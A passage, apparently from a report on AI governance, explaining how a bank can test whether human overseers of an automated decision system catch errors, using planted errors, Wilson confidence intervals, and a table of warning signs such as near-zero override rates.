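3. Ask overseers what would have changed a particular output, and rerun the system to see whether they are right.
4. Compare the time they have for each case with the time a careful colleague needs.
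5. Plant errors among ordinary cases and count how many the overseers catch and how many correct outputs they flag.
6. Follow recent overrides to the end, to see whether the customer's outcome changed and whether anyone looked for the cause.

Only the second step is purely a test of traceability. Until the high-risk rules apply, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* predicts that contracts, if anything, will determine whether human oversight is real. A bank could therefore make its purchase of a system conditional on the fifth step.

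### An acceptance test

Suppose the bank decides in advance that its overseers must catch at least 80% of errors. The auditor plants 60, and they catch 51, or 85%. This looks like a pass, but another 60 errors might have given a different result. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the count:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

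Here *p* is the observed rate of 0.85, *n* is the number of planted errors, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 74% to 92%. Since it includes rates below 80%, the test has not shown that the overseers meet the requirement. Overseers whose true rate was exactly 80% would catch 51 or more of the planted errors about one time in five.

It has not shown that they fall short either. They would have had to catch 55 of the 60 for the whole interval to lie above 80%. If their true rate is about 85%, the auditor needs roughly 250 planted errors to show that it exceeds 80%. That is expensive, so a bank with a smaller budget should either require a higher score or say openly that it accepts more doubt.

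The formula treats the 60 results as independent, which they may not be. If six employees each saw ten errors, the nine misses could be spread fairly evenly, or five employees could have caught every error while the sixth caught only one of ten. In the second case, the bank has almost no oversight whenever the sixth employee is on duty. The auditor should therefore report results for each person and each type of error as well as the total.

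She should also record what happened after the overseers caught each error. If six of their 51 warnings arrived after the refusal had gone out, they prevented only 45 of the 60 errors, or 75%.

Making the test realistic is harder. If 2% of outputs are normally wrong, a test with 60 errors needs 3,000 cases, which take 50 hours to review at a minute each. A test with a higher proportion of errors takes less time, but people who expect errors look harder. Planting errors in everyday work avoids this, provided that someone removes the missed ones before they affect a customer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends planting errors regularly to keep reviewers in practice. However, Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers that a few cases are tests, and afterwards which ones they were, should reduce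 that risk.

Langer and colleagues do not specify how often to repeat such tests. Obvious times are after a new version of the system or a change of staff, since either can make the old result irrelevant.

### Signs that people do not understand a traceable system

Between tests, a manager can look for signs in the records and in conversation. Each has innocent explanations too:

| Sign | What it may mean | What else could produce it |
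|---|---|---|
| Overrides are near zero | Staff approve everything | The system is rarely wrong, or staff correct the input instead of the output |
| Overrides are very frequent | Staff distrust the system or do not follow it | The system is poor, and staff are right |
| Reviews take seconds | Nobody reads the cases | The cases are easy, or staff read them before opening the review screen |
| A reviewer cannot say what would change an output | She does not know how the system behaves | She recognises bad outputs but cannot put her knowledge into words |
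| Written reasons repeat the system's explanation | Staff copy it | The form supplies standard wording, or the explanation is right |
| Nobody opens the logs | Nobody could interpret them | Alerts already bring the important entries to staff |
| Few customers complain | Customers have accepted unexplained decisions | The decisions are good, or customers do not know how to complain or fear the consequences |

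The last row draws on *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026), which also recommends reading individual cases alongside the correction rate, since a high rate does not prove good oversight. Planted errors are the fairer test for a reviewer who cannot explain her decisions, as Clancey's physicians often could not justify rules they applied correctly.

An override rate near zero is the easiest sign to misread. Whether it shows that a person isn't reviewing depends on how often the system is wrong, although *Builder, Defender, Breaker* holds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing at all. Suppose an employee has reviewed 1,000 outputs and overridden none. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer who catches 65% of errors would override about 13 on average, and the chance of overriding none is only a few in a million. If 0.1%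 are wrong, the same reviewer has a slightly better than even chance of overriding none.

The manager therefore needs to estimate the error rate without relying on the overseers. She can do this by having experts recheck a random sample of the outputs that staff approved, without telling the experts what the system or the staff decided.
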